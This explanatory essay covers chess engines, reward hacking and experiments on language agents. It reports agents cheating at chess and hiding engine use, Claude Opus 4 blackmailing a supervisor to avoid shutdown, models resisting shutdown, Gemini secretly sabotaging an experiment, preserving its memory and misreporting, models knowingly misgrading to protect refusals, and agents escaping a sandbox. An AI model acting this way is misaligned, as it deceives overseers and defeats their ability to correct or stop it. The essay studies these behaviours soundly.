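Like the problem-solvers that Newell and Simon described, a chess engine has a generator and a test. The generator lists every legal move in the current position, then every legal reply to each one, and so on. The test is an evaluation function, which scores how good the position is at the end of each sequence of moves. In Stockfish, a neural network does most of the scoring.

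Suppose the engine plays White and looks only one move and one reply ahead. Move A allows two replies, which lead to positions worth +3 and −1 to White. Move B also allows two replies, which lead to positions worth +1 and +2. Black will choose whichever reply is worse for White, so A is worth −1 and B is worth +1. The engine plays B, even though A could lead to the best position of the four.

Engines also save time by skipping lines that can't change the decision. Once this engine has valued B at +1 and found a reply to A worth −1, it can skip the other reply to A. This matters because a typical position has about 35 legal moves, so two moves by each side make about 1.5 million sequences.

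A chess engine searches through positions, each of which records only where the pieces are, whose turn it is, and a few facts about castling, en passant and draws. Because a position includes nothing else, the engine cannot plan to bribe its opponent or guard its power switch. A faster computer lets the engine look further ahead, but the engine still considers only legal moves.

A chess engine pursues instrumental goals within the game, such as capturing pieces and protecting its king, because they help it win. It has no way to represent being turned off, let alone prevent it. Omohundro describes an imaginary chess robot whose only goal is also to win, but which can act on the world outside the board and foresee the results. It therefore has a reason to acquire money and stop people from turning it off.

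Giving an engine the ability to learn doesn't change this. *LLMs and path autonomy* recounts how AlphaZero surpassed the rating of Stockfish 8, a leading engine, after four hours of playing against itself. A later program, MuZero, matched AlphaZero's performance without being given the rules. It learned a model of the game from experience and used that model to search ahead. But its experience consisted of games and its outputs were moves, so it had no opportunity to discover anything it could do to the people running it.

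### The boat that didn't finish the race

A game-playing program can still do something its developers didn't want if the game allows it. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people understand the aim as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used these points as the agent's reward, assuming that a high score would mean a well-driven race.

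The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. Someone who saw only the scores would have thought OpenAI had trained an agent that raced very well.

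This is reward hacking, and an agent can do it without being disobedient or even knowing what a race is. Reinforcement learning makes whatever behavior earned points more likely. Once the agent had found the lagoon by chance, circling there earned more points than racing, so training strengthened circling. The researchers intended the boat to finish the race, but they had not made that part of the reward.

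Developers often reward steps along the way because an agent rewarded only at the finish line may never learn to reach it. DeepMind (2020) explains that these bonuses can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". To make a bonus potential-based, developers give every place on the course a number, such as its distance from the start, and reward the change in that number. Leaving discounting aside, a boat that goes from 40 to 45 earns 5 points and loses them when it returns to 40, so it gains nothing by circling. If the bonus were instead a point for each of three targets on the circle, 100 circles would earn 300 points. A potential-based bonus leaves the best policy the same as it would be under the reward for the final result, so it can't correct any mistakes developers make in that reward.

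The boat supports the premise that better solvers find more harmful options, because a weaker agent that never discovered the lagoon might have gone round the course roughly as the researchers wanted. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Alexander Pan and others that found something similar in four domains, where stronger optimisation could raise the measured reward while worsening performance on the intended task. But unexpected solutions can also be good. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) mentions a simulated robot that slid down slopes instead of walking, but also antennas for NASA that an evolutionary search produced and that worked better than human designs.

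OpenAI suggested three remedies. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish. People could give feedback while the agent trained. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" goal for a new one. OpenAI warned that the third could also go wrong, because an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road is never very serious.

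Language models now have much of this common sense, as GPT-4o's answers about curing cancer suggested. If the boat went wrong only because it didn't know what people meant, a language agent playing chess should play chess without altering the game.

### Palisade's experiment

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the offensive capabilities of AI, tested this in early 2025. It told language agents to win against the chess engine Stockfish, which none of them could beat by normal play. The agents played Black and entered their moves through a command line, which also let them do other things on the computer running the game. They had a scratchpad for their reasoning, so the researchers could read some of what led to each action. The instructions invited the agents to look around before starting.

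Some agents altered the game or got help from a chess engine instead of relying on their own moves. In one game that it was losing, o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, wrote that its task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". Ignorance of human expectations can't explain that run, because the agent recognised the unstated rule of fair play and treated its absence from the instructions as permission to break it.

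The rates varied widely between models. Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing* gives early figures of 37% for o1-preview and about 10% for DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model. In the final version of the paper, according to Ward, o1-preview attempted to tamper in 36% of 123 runs. With a sample that size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 28% and 45%. OpenAI's later model o3 tampered in 88% of its runs and never won a game normally.

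Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that the older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tampered only when the researchers prompted them further, while newer models cheated without encouragement. Ward gives two reasons to doubt that this difference is a straightforward effect of capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tampered under the standard prompt even with its reasoning mode switched off, so reasoning at length during the game wasn't necessary. The released versions of o1 and o3-mini made no attempts, but an unusual number of their runs failed for technical reasons, so it is unclear whether they declined to cheat or never got far enough to try.

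Training offers a partial explanation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that training for reasoning increased the rate of such behaviour by an average of 301% in coding tasks, against 43% in other tasks. Many of the training tasks for these models involve code, so training may have rewarded similar shortcuts. Playing chess through a command line is more like a coding task than an ordinary chess game.

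The agents' behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt. The Decoder reports that o1-preview was told to beat a "powerful" chess engine, and that the researchers thought this word alone might have been enough to make it tamper with the game. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet began tampering after a prompt that stressed their opponent's strength. A fixed tendency to cheat would not depend so much on how the opponent was described.

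The experiment has other weaknesses. All the results come from one artificial task, and the judges disagreed about up to a quarter of the runs. The agents had no honest way to succeed, which may have suggested to them that the researchers expected something unusual. Some press coverage went far beyond the evidence, and Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* offers more credible explanations than the one in its title. The researchers wrote that the world had not yet reached the scenario of the Terminator films, in which AI controls all civilian and military infrastructure, but they worried that the use of AI was growing faster than people's ability to make it safe.

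### One changed sentence

More capable models still do this. In September 2026 Dean Valentine published a variant in which agents play an unnamed opponent (Stockfish) on a computer where they can also access a chess engine. A run counts as cheating if the agent uses that engine for help during the game. In the prompt, Valentine told the agent that the aim was to measure its ability to beat the best chess algorithms.

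Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, repeated the test but changed one sentence so that the aim was to measure the agent's "chess ability with other players". Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, kept the original aim but added that "your own ability" means what the agent can work out by its own thinking. The table shows how often agents used the engine.

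| Test | Agent | Original wording | Changed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 90% of 20 runs | 15% of 20 runs |
| Phan and colleagues | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 30% of 20 runs | 0% of 20 runs |
| Hoang | GPT-6 Astra | 20 of 20 runs | 0 of 5 runs |

Phan and colleagues think the original sentence posed an obviously impossible task and left agents unsure what people expected of them. Their replacement doesn't show which problem mattered, because it both made the task sound achievable and changed the stated purpose of the test. Hoang's version separates the two better, because GPT-6 Astra still faced an opponent it couldn't beat, but after reading the definition it lost without tampering with the engine.

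That favours Hoang's view that the original wording was ambiguous. A model trained to use tools might reasonably count the tools around it as part of its ability, much as an accountant would count a spreadsheet. But five runs are very few. An agent that cheated 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not cheating in any of them. In Hoang's 20 runs with the original wording, GPT-6 Astra won 19 games and drew one, and never disclosed in its final answer that it had used the engine. The omission proves little, because a model that thought the engine was allowed might not mention it either, but it would have misled anyone who took those wins as a measure of the model's chess.

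Ambiguity can't explain all the cheating. CheatBench includes games of chess and Go in which the agent starts from a favourable position against another language model, so it has a real chance of winning honestly. A planted clue leads to an engine, and calling the engine counts as cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, while Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of games, GPT-6 Astra in 25%, GPT-6 Sol in 82% and Grok 4.7 in every game. In separate chess runs, Phan and colleagues added the words "Don't cheat!" to the prompt. With that instruction, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 didn't cheat at all, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87% of games.

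An agent's behavior also depends on the software around the model. Each of these agents consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model information and carries out its commands. When Phan and colleagues ran the same models in a general harness instead of the developers' own, cheating at board games rose from 50% to 94% for Muse Spark 1.3 and from 0% to 26% for Claude Opus 5, but fell from 31% to 14% for Kimi K3.

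Developers seem to be reducing the tendency. *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026) describes a promising change in training that discourages cheating, and *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheat far less than before. But models may cheat less in tests partly because they recognise the tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in 34% of runs of one planted test, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same statement made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative.

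### Having the option and taking it

An agent chooses a harmful solution only if one is available, the agent finds it, and the agent ranks it highest among its options. The game-playing systems differ on each of these conditions.

| System | Unwanted option within reach? | Does it lose by the agent's ranking? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | No, only legal moves | Its score ignores everything outside the game | It plays chess |
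| The racing boat | Yes, circling the lagoon | No, circling scores more than finishing | It circles |
| GPT-6 Astra, original chess wording | Yes, using the engine | Usually not | It cheats in 90% to 100% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra with "own ability" defined | Yes, using the engine | Apparently yes | It plays honestly in five runs and loses |

Stockfish ignores harm completely, so it fits the premise that the score doesn't fully count the harm. It is safe because it has no harmful option available. In the bottom row, the agent has such an option and has already shown that it can find the engine, and only its choice has changed.

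The chance that an agent cheats is the chance that a shortcut exists, times the chance that the agent finds it (capability), times the chance that it then takes it (propensity). If a shortcut always exists, and an agent finds it in 50% of runs and takes it in 40% of those, the agent cheats in 20% of runs. A more capable successor that finds the shortcut in 90% of runs and is equally willing to take it cheats in 36%. If better training also reduces the successor's willingness to 10%, its rate falls to 9%, less than half the weaker agent's. If no shortcut exists, the rate is zero regardless of capability or propensity.

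Phan and colleagues gave models four kinds of task outside games, and measured separately how often the models found planted clues and how often they acted on them. On average, the earlier models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than newer models did, and acted on fewer of those they found. Greater capability could explain why the newer models found more clues, but it doesn't by itself explain why they were more willing to use them, which is a matter of propensity.

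Giving an agent an honest way to stop can also help. The agents in Palisade's experiment had only been told to win. In one test in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, agents had several tasks to complete, but the description of one was missing. When the prompt told them to skip any task they couldn't solve, most models invented an answer in fewer than 3% of runs, and Grok did in 7%. The same approach worked less well when agents had to write code against a faulty test.

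### Drexler's bounded services

If chess engines are safe because of what they can't do, perhaps developers could build all advanced AI in a similar way. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made a broad case for this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), before language agents existed. He argues that people who study superintelligence have usually imagined a single mind pursuing goals, a picture that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He suggests looking instead at how developers produce AI systems and what the systems do, which is provide services by performing tasks.

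On this view, a society could have superhuman ability in every field without building a superhuman agent. One system would translate languages, another would design engines, and others would develop new services when people needed them. Drexler calls this collection comprehensive AI services. These systems could also produce agents, but progress wouldn't depend on them. Even AI that speeds up AI research could consist of many specialised tools, with people guiding and monitoring the work.

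Drexler's main example is translation. A translator needs to know a great deal about the world because the right word often depends on what a text is about, and a superhuman translator might know more than any person. But it can use all that knowledge while doing nothing except translating. Drexler therefore separates how much a system knows from how wide its task is. His translator would be safe despite knowing about almost everything, whereas a chess engine is safe partly because it knows nothing outside chess.

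Drexler also uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against the more alarming conclusions drawn from instrumental convergence. If almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal, then it can serve goals that are limited in scope and time, some of which give a system no reason to seek power. This answers the claim that high intelligence must bring unlimited ambition, but it doesn't show that training will reliably produce the limited goals developers intend, which it failed to do in the boat example.

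He accepts that services could help people with bad intentions, support addictive products, or make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent. He also thinks researchers need to study when a collection of services might start behaving like an agent, and warns that competition could favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good.

The usual reply is that buyers want agents with broad freedom of action, because each limit on an agent leaves more work for a person. The hospital manager who wants a lower electricity bill could use one service to compare tariffs, another to choose lamps and a third to plan the installation. But she would have to work out which services she needed, pass information between them, and deal with whatever none of them covered. An agent with access to her email and the hospital's accounts could do all of it overnight, but the same access would also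 let it tamper with the meter readings.

Drexler disputes how much buyers would gain. He argues that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value beyond what a full range of AI services provides, that human oversight is useful in itself and not just a delay, and that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. The last point is compatible with the hospital example, since the manager can keep the important decisions and still want to delegate the phone calls.

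The arrival of general language agents counts against Drexler's forecast. Developers now sell models that can write software, do research and run other programs, often through the same command line. Palisade's agents could tamper with the game because they had access to a command line. A program that accepted only legal moves would have been enough for chess and would have made the tampering impossible. Developers give agents broader tools because most work isn't like chess, and nobody can list in advance every action a software project will need.

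His proposal has held up much better as advice. Developers can give a general model a narrow set of actions for a particular job, so that it works as a service there even though the same model acts freely elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra would be about as safe as Stockfish at chess if it could only submit moves. But limiting a service does not limit the agent that uses it. In the chess tests, the engine was a bounded service that worked as intended, and the cheating came from agents that were free to call it.

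Leaving an action out of a system is also different from putting a barrier around a system that can take that action. Stockfish needs no barrier to keep it within the game, because its search covers only chess moves. A general agent in a closed test environment can usually still write programs and send commands, so getting past the barrier is another problem it might solve, as Omohundro expected of his chess robot. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of such an environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI named reward hacking as a contributing factor.

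## Tests in which a model faces replacement or shutdown

Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that an agent able to foresee its own shutdown would usually have a reason to prevent it, whatever its final goal. Stuart Russell summarized the reasoning as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line quoted in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. Unlike a chess engine, which can't represent being turned off, a language agent can read about its shutdown in an email. Since 2025, researchers have tested the prediction by telling language agents that someone is about to switch them off or replace them.

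An agent that resists in such a test might value its own survival as a final goal. It might only want to finish its task, which is all Russell's line requires. Or it might believe that the researchers have set it a puzzle whose solution is to avoid the shutdown. These explanations lead to different forecasts, so much of the argument about the tests is over which one is correct.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

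In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments in which models worked for a simulated company. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the scenario that drew the most attention, in which Claude Opus 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

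According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct at rates of up to 96%, and was most likely to do so when it faced replacement or when its assigned goals conflicted directly. Models from other developers behaved similarly and often disobeyed explicit instructions. Replacement and goal conflict relate to different items in Bostrom's list, because a model may be protecting itself in the first case and one of its assigned goals in the second.

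We can't infer from the 96% figure how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office, where it could simply raise an objection. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that Anthropic's own supplementary material describes a scenario that put strong pressure on the model and left it no other way to achieve its goal. Claude still had a choice, because it could have accepted the shutdown.

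Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed nobody in the original scenario. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the blackmail rate rose to about 7%, so the perfect score depended partly on Claude noticing that the scenario was artificial. If the suppression was thorough, though, most of the improvement over Opus 4 had another cause, probably training.

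### Maths problems and an off switch

Palisade Research, which ran the chess experiment, also ran a simpler test in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model in a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs.

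In that version, Palisade had not told the models to allow the shutdown. When it added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when Palisade told it to comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% when Palisade told it that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda looked more closely at the role of wording in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

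| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| The instructions don't mention shutdown | 7% |
| The instructions warn of a possible shutdown and tell Gemini to allow it | 84% |
| They add that shutdown takes priority over everything else, and explain how to comply | 100% |
| They also say that a newer model will replace Gemini, which the developers will wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after Gemini has finished the maths | 100% |

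DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in finished answers early, so the 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's figures. Comparing the versions of the test is more useful. If Gemini had valued its survival strongly, it should have resisted both when told it would be wiped and when shut down after finishing the maths. It didn't resist in either case. A model that only wanted to finish its task would stop willingly once it had finished, as Gemini did.

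Gemini's written reasoning gives some support to the idea that it treated the situation as a puzzle. In the original version, 33% of the runs where it failed to comply included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. After an advance warning it failed much less often, but 89% of those failures included this reasoning.

With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Google DeepMind concluded that the test mainly reveals a risk of accidents, in which unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended. It didn't claim that these instructions would work everywhere. Even 1,000 runs without a failure wouldn't rule out a true failure rate of 0.3%, since a model that failed that often would have a 5% chance of passing every run.

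A member of the Palisade team replied that the two groups largely agreed. Palisade had never claimed that the models wanted to survive, and it also thought they were mostly trying to complete the task. But the instruction giving shutdown priority hadn't eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. The team member added that there are so many possible prompts that researchers can find one to remove any particular behaviour. It therefore matters how hard researchers had to search for a prompt that produced the behaviour, and Palisade had seen it on roughly its second attempt.

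The comments below DeepMind's post include a long exchange about whether a wish to finish the maths counts as instrumental convergence. One commenter argued that it obviously does, because the theory has always been that agents will avoid shutdown for the sake of whatever else they want. A co-author of the post distinguished this from a general tendency towards self-preservation that training might instil and that would carry over from one task to the next. He was much less worried about a model that takes its goal from the prompt, because a user can add a limit to the same prompt. The commenter replied that a goal of self-preservation needn't carry over, because the model could work out afresh in each session that staying on would help with its task.

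The commenter is right about what the theory predicts, since the goal of fetching coffee is enough to make Russell's robot resist shutdown. But the experiment also supports DeepMind's more hopeful point. A clear instruction acts like the two-button world's penalty for continuing. Avoiding shutdown would still help the model with the maths, but the instruction makes it rank that below stopping. In Thorstad's terms, the maths test is evidence for Goal Pursuit but not for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

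### Nim, desserts and actors

In the 1970s the psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to teach language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. After recording and counting Nim's signs, he realised that the trainers had been prompting the right ones without noticing. Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on whether AI systems secretly pursue misaligned goals. They object to striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories, and words such as "pretending" that attribute a mind to the model. They say they want better methods because the risk deserves to be taken seriously.

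They compare the shutdown tests to a case in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. Nobody would call the model a threat to humanity if it wavered between the two. Yet they think this case has the same structure as a test in which a model must answer as many questions as possible and also shut itself down.

The comparison explains why a control condition is useful, and DeepMind's version, in which the shutdown comes after the maths, is a good example. The comparison fits Palisade's results less well. Three models kept working in about nine runs out of ten when nobody had told them to accept the shutdown, so they were consistently ranking the task above the warning rather than wavering. The subject of the conflict also matters for safety, because an agent that can't tell which of two instructions comes first may be dangerous when someone needs to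 stop it, even if the same confusion is harmless when it serves dessert.

Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. Models are trained on many stories about machines that resist being shut down, and a test scenario with a secret affair and a 5 p.m. deadline resembles fiction. This is a good reason not to infer a lasting desire for survival from one such test. It is less reassuring about what an agent will do, because an agent playing a blackmailer with access to a real email account would, unlike an actor, send the threat.

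Something similar has happened outside the laboratory. Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which a volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected an autonomous agent's contribution. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The agent wasn't facing shutdown, and one incident can't show how often this happens, but it does show that an agent can try to coerce someone without a researcher designing the scenario.

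### Ordinary work with an honest way out

An experiment can check the criticism about closed exits. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent has to finish some analyses before the company decommissions the machine the agent is using. It can ask for an extension or interfere with the controls that will end its session.

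Agents took the shortcut, or a similar one in another task, in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the ordinary version, or 33 more runs out of 210. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

Summerfield and colleagues were therefore right to suspect that the lack of alternatives inflates the rates. But workers do sometimes face tasks they can't complete, and an agent whose official route is blocked can still report that it couldn't finish. Agents broke the rules 15.7 points more often in that situation than when they could succeed honestly, which is useful to know for any job that might turn out to be impossible.

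In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) test shutdown in even plainer settings. They take a recording of an agent working on software, insert a request to stop, and observe the model's next response. The agent can check a digital signature to confirm that its operator sent the request. Across 63,000 tests on seven models, the models did not comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers.

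The signature made a large difference. The table gives results for five of the models on command-line tasks. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers hid a false stop request in a file the agent would read, so that the correct response was to ignore it.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Obeyed a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
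| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

When requests had no signature, Claude Fable 5 looked far more resistant than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini also obeyed most of the false requests, so a stranger could use them to disrupt its work. Much of Fable's apparent resistance seems to have been caution about who was asking, because it disappeared once Fable could check.

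Agents sometimes resisted even after that doubt was gone. In the sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures in those sessions, the agent gave as its reason that the task came first. In another test, Kimi K3 was told to stop because it had used nearly all its token budget, and it responded as Russell predicted, though on a small scale, writing that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

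More capable models didn't resist more. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of tests in every setting with a signature, and Qwen 3.8 27B, a comparatively small model, had the highest failure rate. Palisade had found the reverse in 2025, when the three most capable models it tested resisted most. Developers may have trained newer models to stop, and the signature removed one reason for refusing. The strongest models may also be better at spotting tests, but the sessions with real developers were hard to recognise as tests. Other language models, acting as judges, rated the likelihood that these sessions were tests at 0.79 on average, compared with 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use.

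Biyani and colleagues name a more serious gap. They measure whether an agent stops when asked, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. Their agents also had only the goals users gave them, and a model with a misaligned goal from training might have a stronger reason to keep going.

### Objections, fraud and dishonest grading

The 2026 successor to Anthropic's blackmail study looked for other kinds of misconduct. Lynch and colleagues invented scenarios, used an automated auditor to run them with 14 models, and estimated how often the worst behaviour recurred. Most of the scenarios don't threaten the model. The table shows results from 20 runs per model, except for grading, which has 90 attempts per model.

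| Scene | Behaviour | Results |
|---|---|---|
| An agent objects to a planned experiment on an AI model | Secretly sabotages the experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro 11 of 20, Kimi K2.6 1 of 20, ten other models 0 |
| A founder hides a payment to himself from investors | Alters company records for him | DeepSeek V4 20 of 20, Grok 4.3 19 of 20, Claude Opus 4.8 1 of 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0 |
| A model grades whether another model obeyed, for use in training | Knowingly gives the wrong grade | Claude Mythos Preview 86%, Claude Opus 4.8 74%, GPT-5.5 11%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 1% |
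| An agent learns that its company is misreporting a safety result | Leaks confidential information | Claude Opus 4.7 3 of 20, six models 1 of 20, six models 0 |

In the sabotage scene, Gemini thought the experiment would take away a model's ability to withdraw consent. After the project leader overruled it, Gemini secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported that it had gone normally. It admitted this only when asked directly. Most other models that interfered told the team what they had done. In the leaking scene, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a frightened employee evidence and helped her word a public question. The researchers could not reliably count such coaching, so the table includes only leaks by the model itself.

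The grading test comes closest to testing for an instrumental goal on Bostrom's list, keeping one's final goals. The models read transcripts in which Claude had refused to help with mass surveillance or experiments meant to distress AI systems. The correct grade was "non-compliant", but the prompt said that this grade would train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade in 86% of attempts. When the prompt reversed the consequences, so that "compliant" would discourage refusals, it gave the wrong grade in only 17%. Some of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning mentioned the effect on "future versions of me", while in other reasoning transcripts the only objection was to making AI less willing to refuse harmful requests.

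A stricter definition of the grades cut Mythos Preview's errors to 7%, mostly because the model openly declined to grade, which Anthropic's rules permit. Anthropic's models may also look worse than others because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to consider important and didn't search as hard for causes that GPT or Gemini might defend.

Obedience wouldn't have prevented all of this harm. An agent that followed every instruction would pass the shutdown tests but would also help the founder deceive his investors. Lynch and colleagues think the right response in all four scenes is to object or refuse openly. An agent that did this would have to care enough about people to refuse the founder, without using that concern to justify deceiving or overriding its operator.

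Only one of the new cases involves a shutdown. Gemini 3.1 Pro was instructed to accept it gracefully, but wrote "I can't risk being deleted" and tried to preserve its memory, first openly and then in secret. Gemini had no unfinished maths that could explain this, although the operator had asked it to complete a few final tasks. This case is the closest in the study to a wish for survival, but it is a single transcript, the kind of evidence Summerfield and colleagues warn against relying on. Lynch and colleagues advise caution about all their rates because they deliberately searched for failures and refined the scenarios against particular models.

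### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Most of these models stop when the request is clear, but the theorems about the two-button world suggest that most possible goals favour continuing. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a way to build a capable agent that wouldn't resist shutdown even if its goals were bad. Thornley assumes that developers may fail both to give an agent the right goals and to make it dislike resisting shutdown. Both tasks depend on complicated human preferences, so he looks for a simpler property to train.

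If an agent with complete preferences values a short life and a long life exactly equally, one extra paperclip in the long life gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and one extra paperclip in the short life gives it a reason to seek shutdown. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between the two lives, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, a small improvement to either life doesn't make the agent prefer it.

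Thornley wants agents to have such a gap between any two lives of different lengths, however good or bad those lives are. Agents can have ordinary preferences between lives of the same length, and these preferences make them useful. He calls this "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is roughly the agent's life up to shutdown.

Thornley argues that an agent like this wouldn't choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because no real action settles the time of shutdown for certain. Resisting may fail, and an agent that cooperates may still stay on for a while. Both choices are gambles over the same possible lifespans, and the agent won't give anything up to make one lifespan more likely than another. Similarly, if a wheel picks your free ice cream and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the shop to bias the wheel.

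His worked example uses a misaligned agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. The agent has to give up one paperclip to resist shutdown, but resisting makes it much more likely to run for longer.

| Choice | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

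An ordinary expected utility maximiser compares the 1.2 paperclips it expects from allowing shutdown with the 1.8 it expects from resisting, and so it resists. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each lifespan. If shutdown comes early, allowing it gives 1 paperclip instead of 0, and if shutdown comes late, allowing it gives 3 instead of 2. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the agent allows it, even though its preferences give no weight to the people who want to switch it off.

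The proof requires that resisting shutdown leave the agent at least slightly worse off. If resisting had no downside, allowing shutdown would no longer be better for each lifespan. The proposal also depends on training the agent to have the right kind of gap in its preferences. Thornley suggests giving an agent less reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length, so that it learns to vary them. The method has worked on simple reinforcement learning agents, which are very different from a language agent with access to email.

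John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that incomplete preferences make agents follow strategies that are worse by the agents' own standards. Sami Petersen disputes this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Thornley replies much as he did to the money pump. Some philosophers call it irrational to let past choices affect present ones, but he answers that an engineer only needs the behaviour to be possible.

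### Thorstad's dog

Thorstad doubts that the problem is severe enough to justify such measures. Anyone who argues that AI might cause an existential catastrophe has to explain why people couldn't just turn it off. He says they would have to show that it is hard to build a competent agent that would stop on request when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe, not just that some agents sometimes resist. The models Palisade tested were solving maths problems, and most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer came from Grok 4.

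An earlier theorem by Thornley shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will try to prevent shutdown. Thorstad answers that an agent might want to continue only until someone urgently asks it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but prefers to drop it once he tells it to. The request is also evidence of harm, because people rarely shout "stop" at a machine that is doing none. An agent that cares at all about people's welfare or wishes then has a new reason to stop. Thorstad adds that his dog is not perfectly obedient, but is not a danger to him either.

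He makes a related objection to Krakovna and Kramar, who treated all goals that fit an agent's training as equally likely. An agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar settings may also honour them in new ones, just as someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they were never taught about albino snakes.

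These objections work against anyone who predicts catastrophe from how a model behaves in a maths quiz, but they are weaker against the case Thornley has in mind. For an agent that wants only paperclips, an urgent request to stop is evidence that it may soon lose the chance to make more. Thorstad accepts that defenders could rescue the argument by showing that future agents will be largely indifferent to human preferences, but says they have not yet done so. The disagreement therefore depends on how badly training can fail. Present models' behaviour in low-stakes tests is only modest evidence about that, since none of them had much to gain by resisting.

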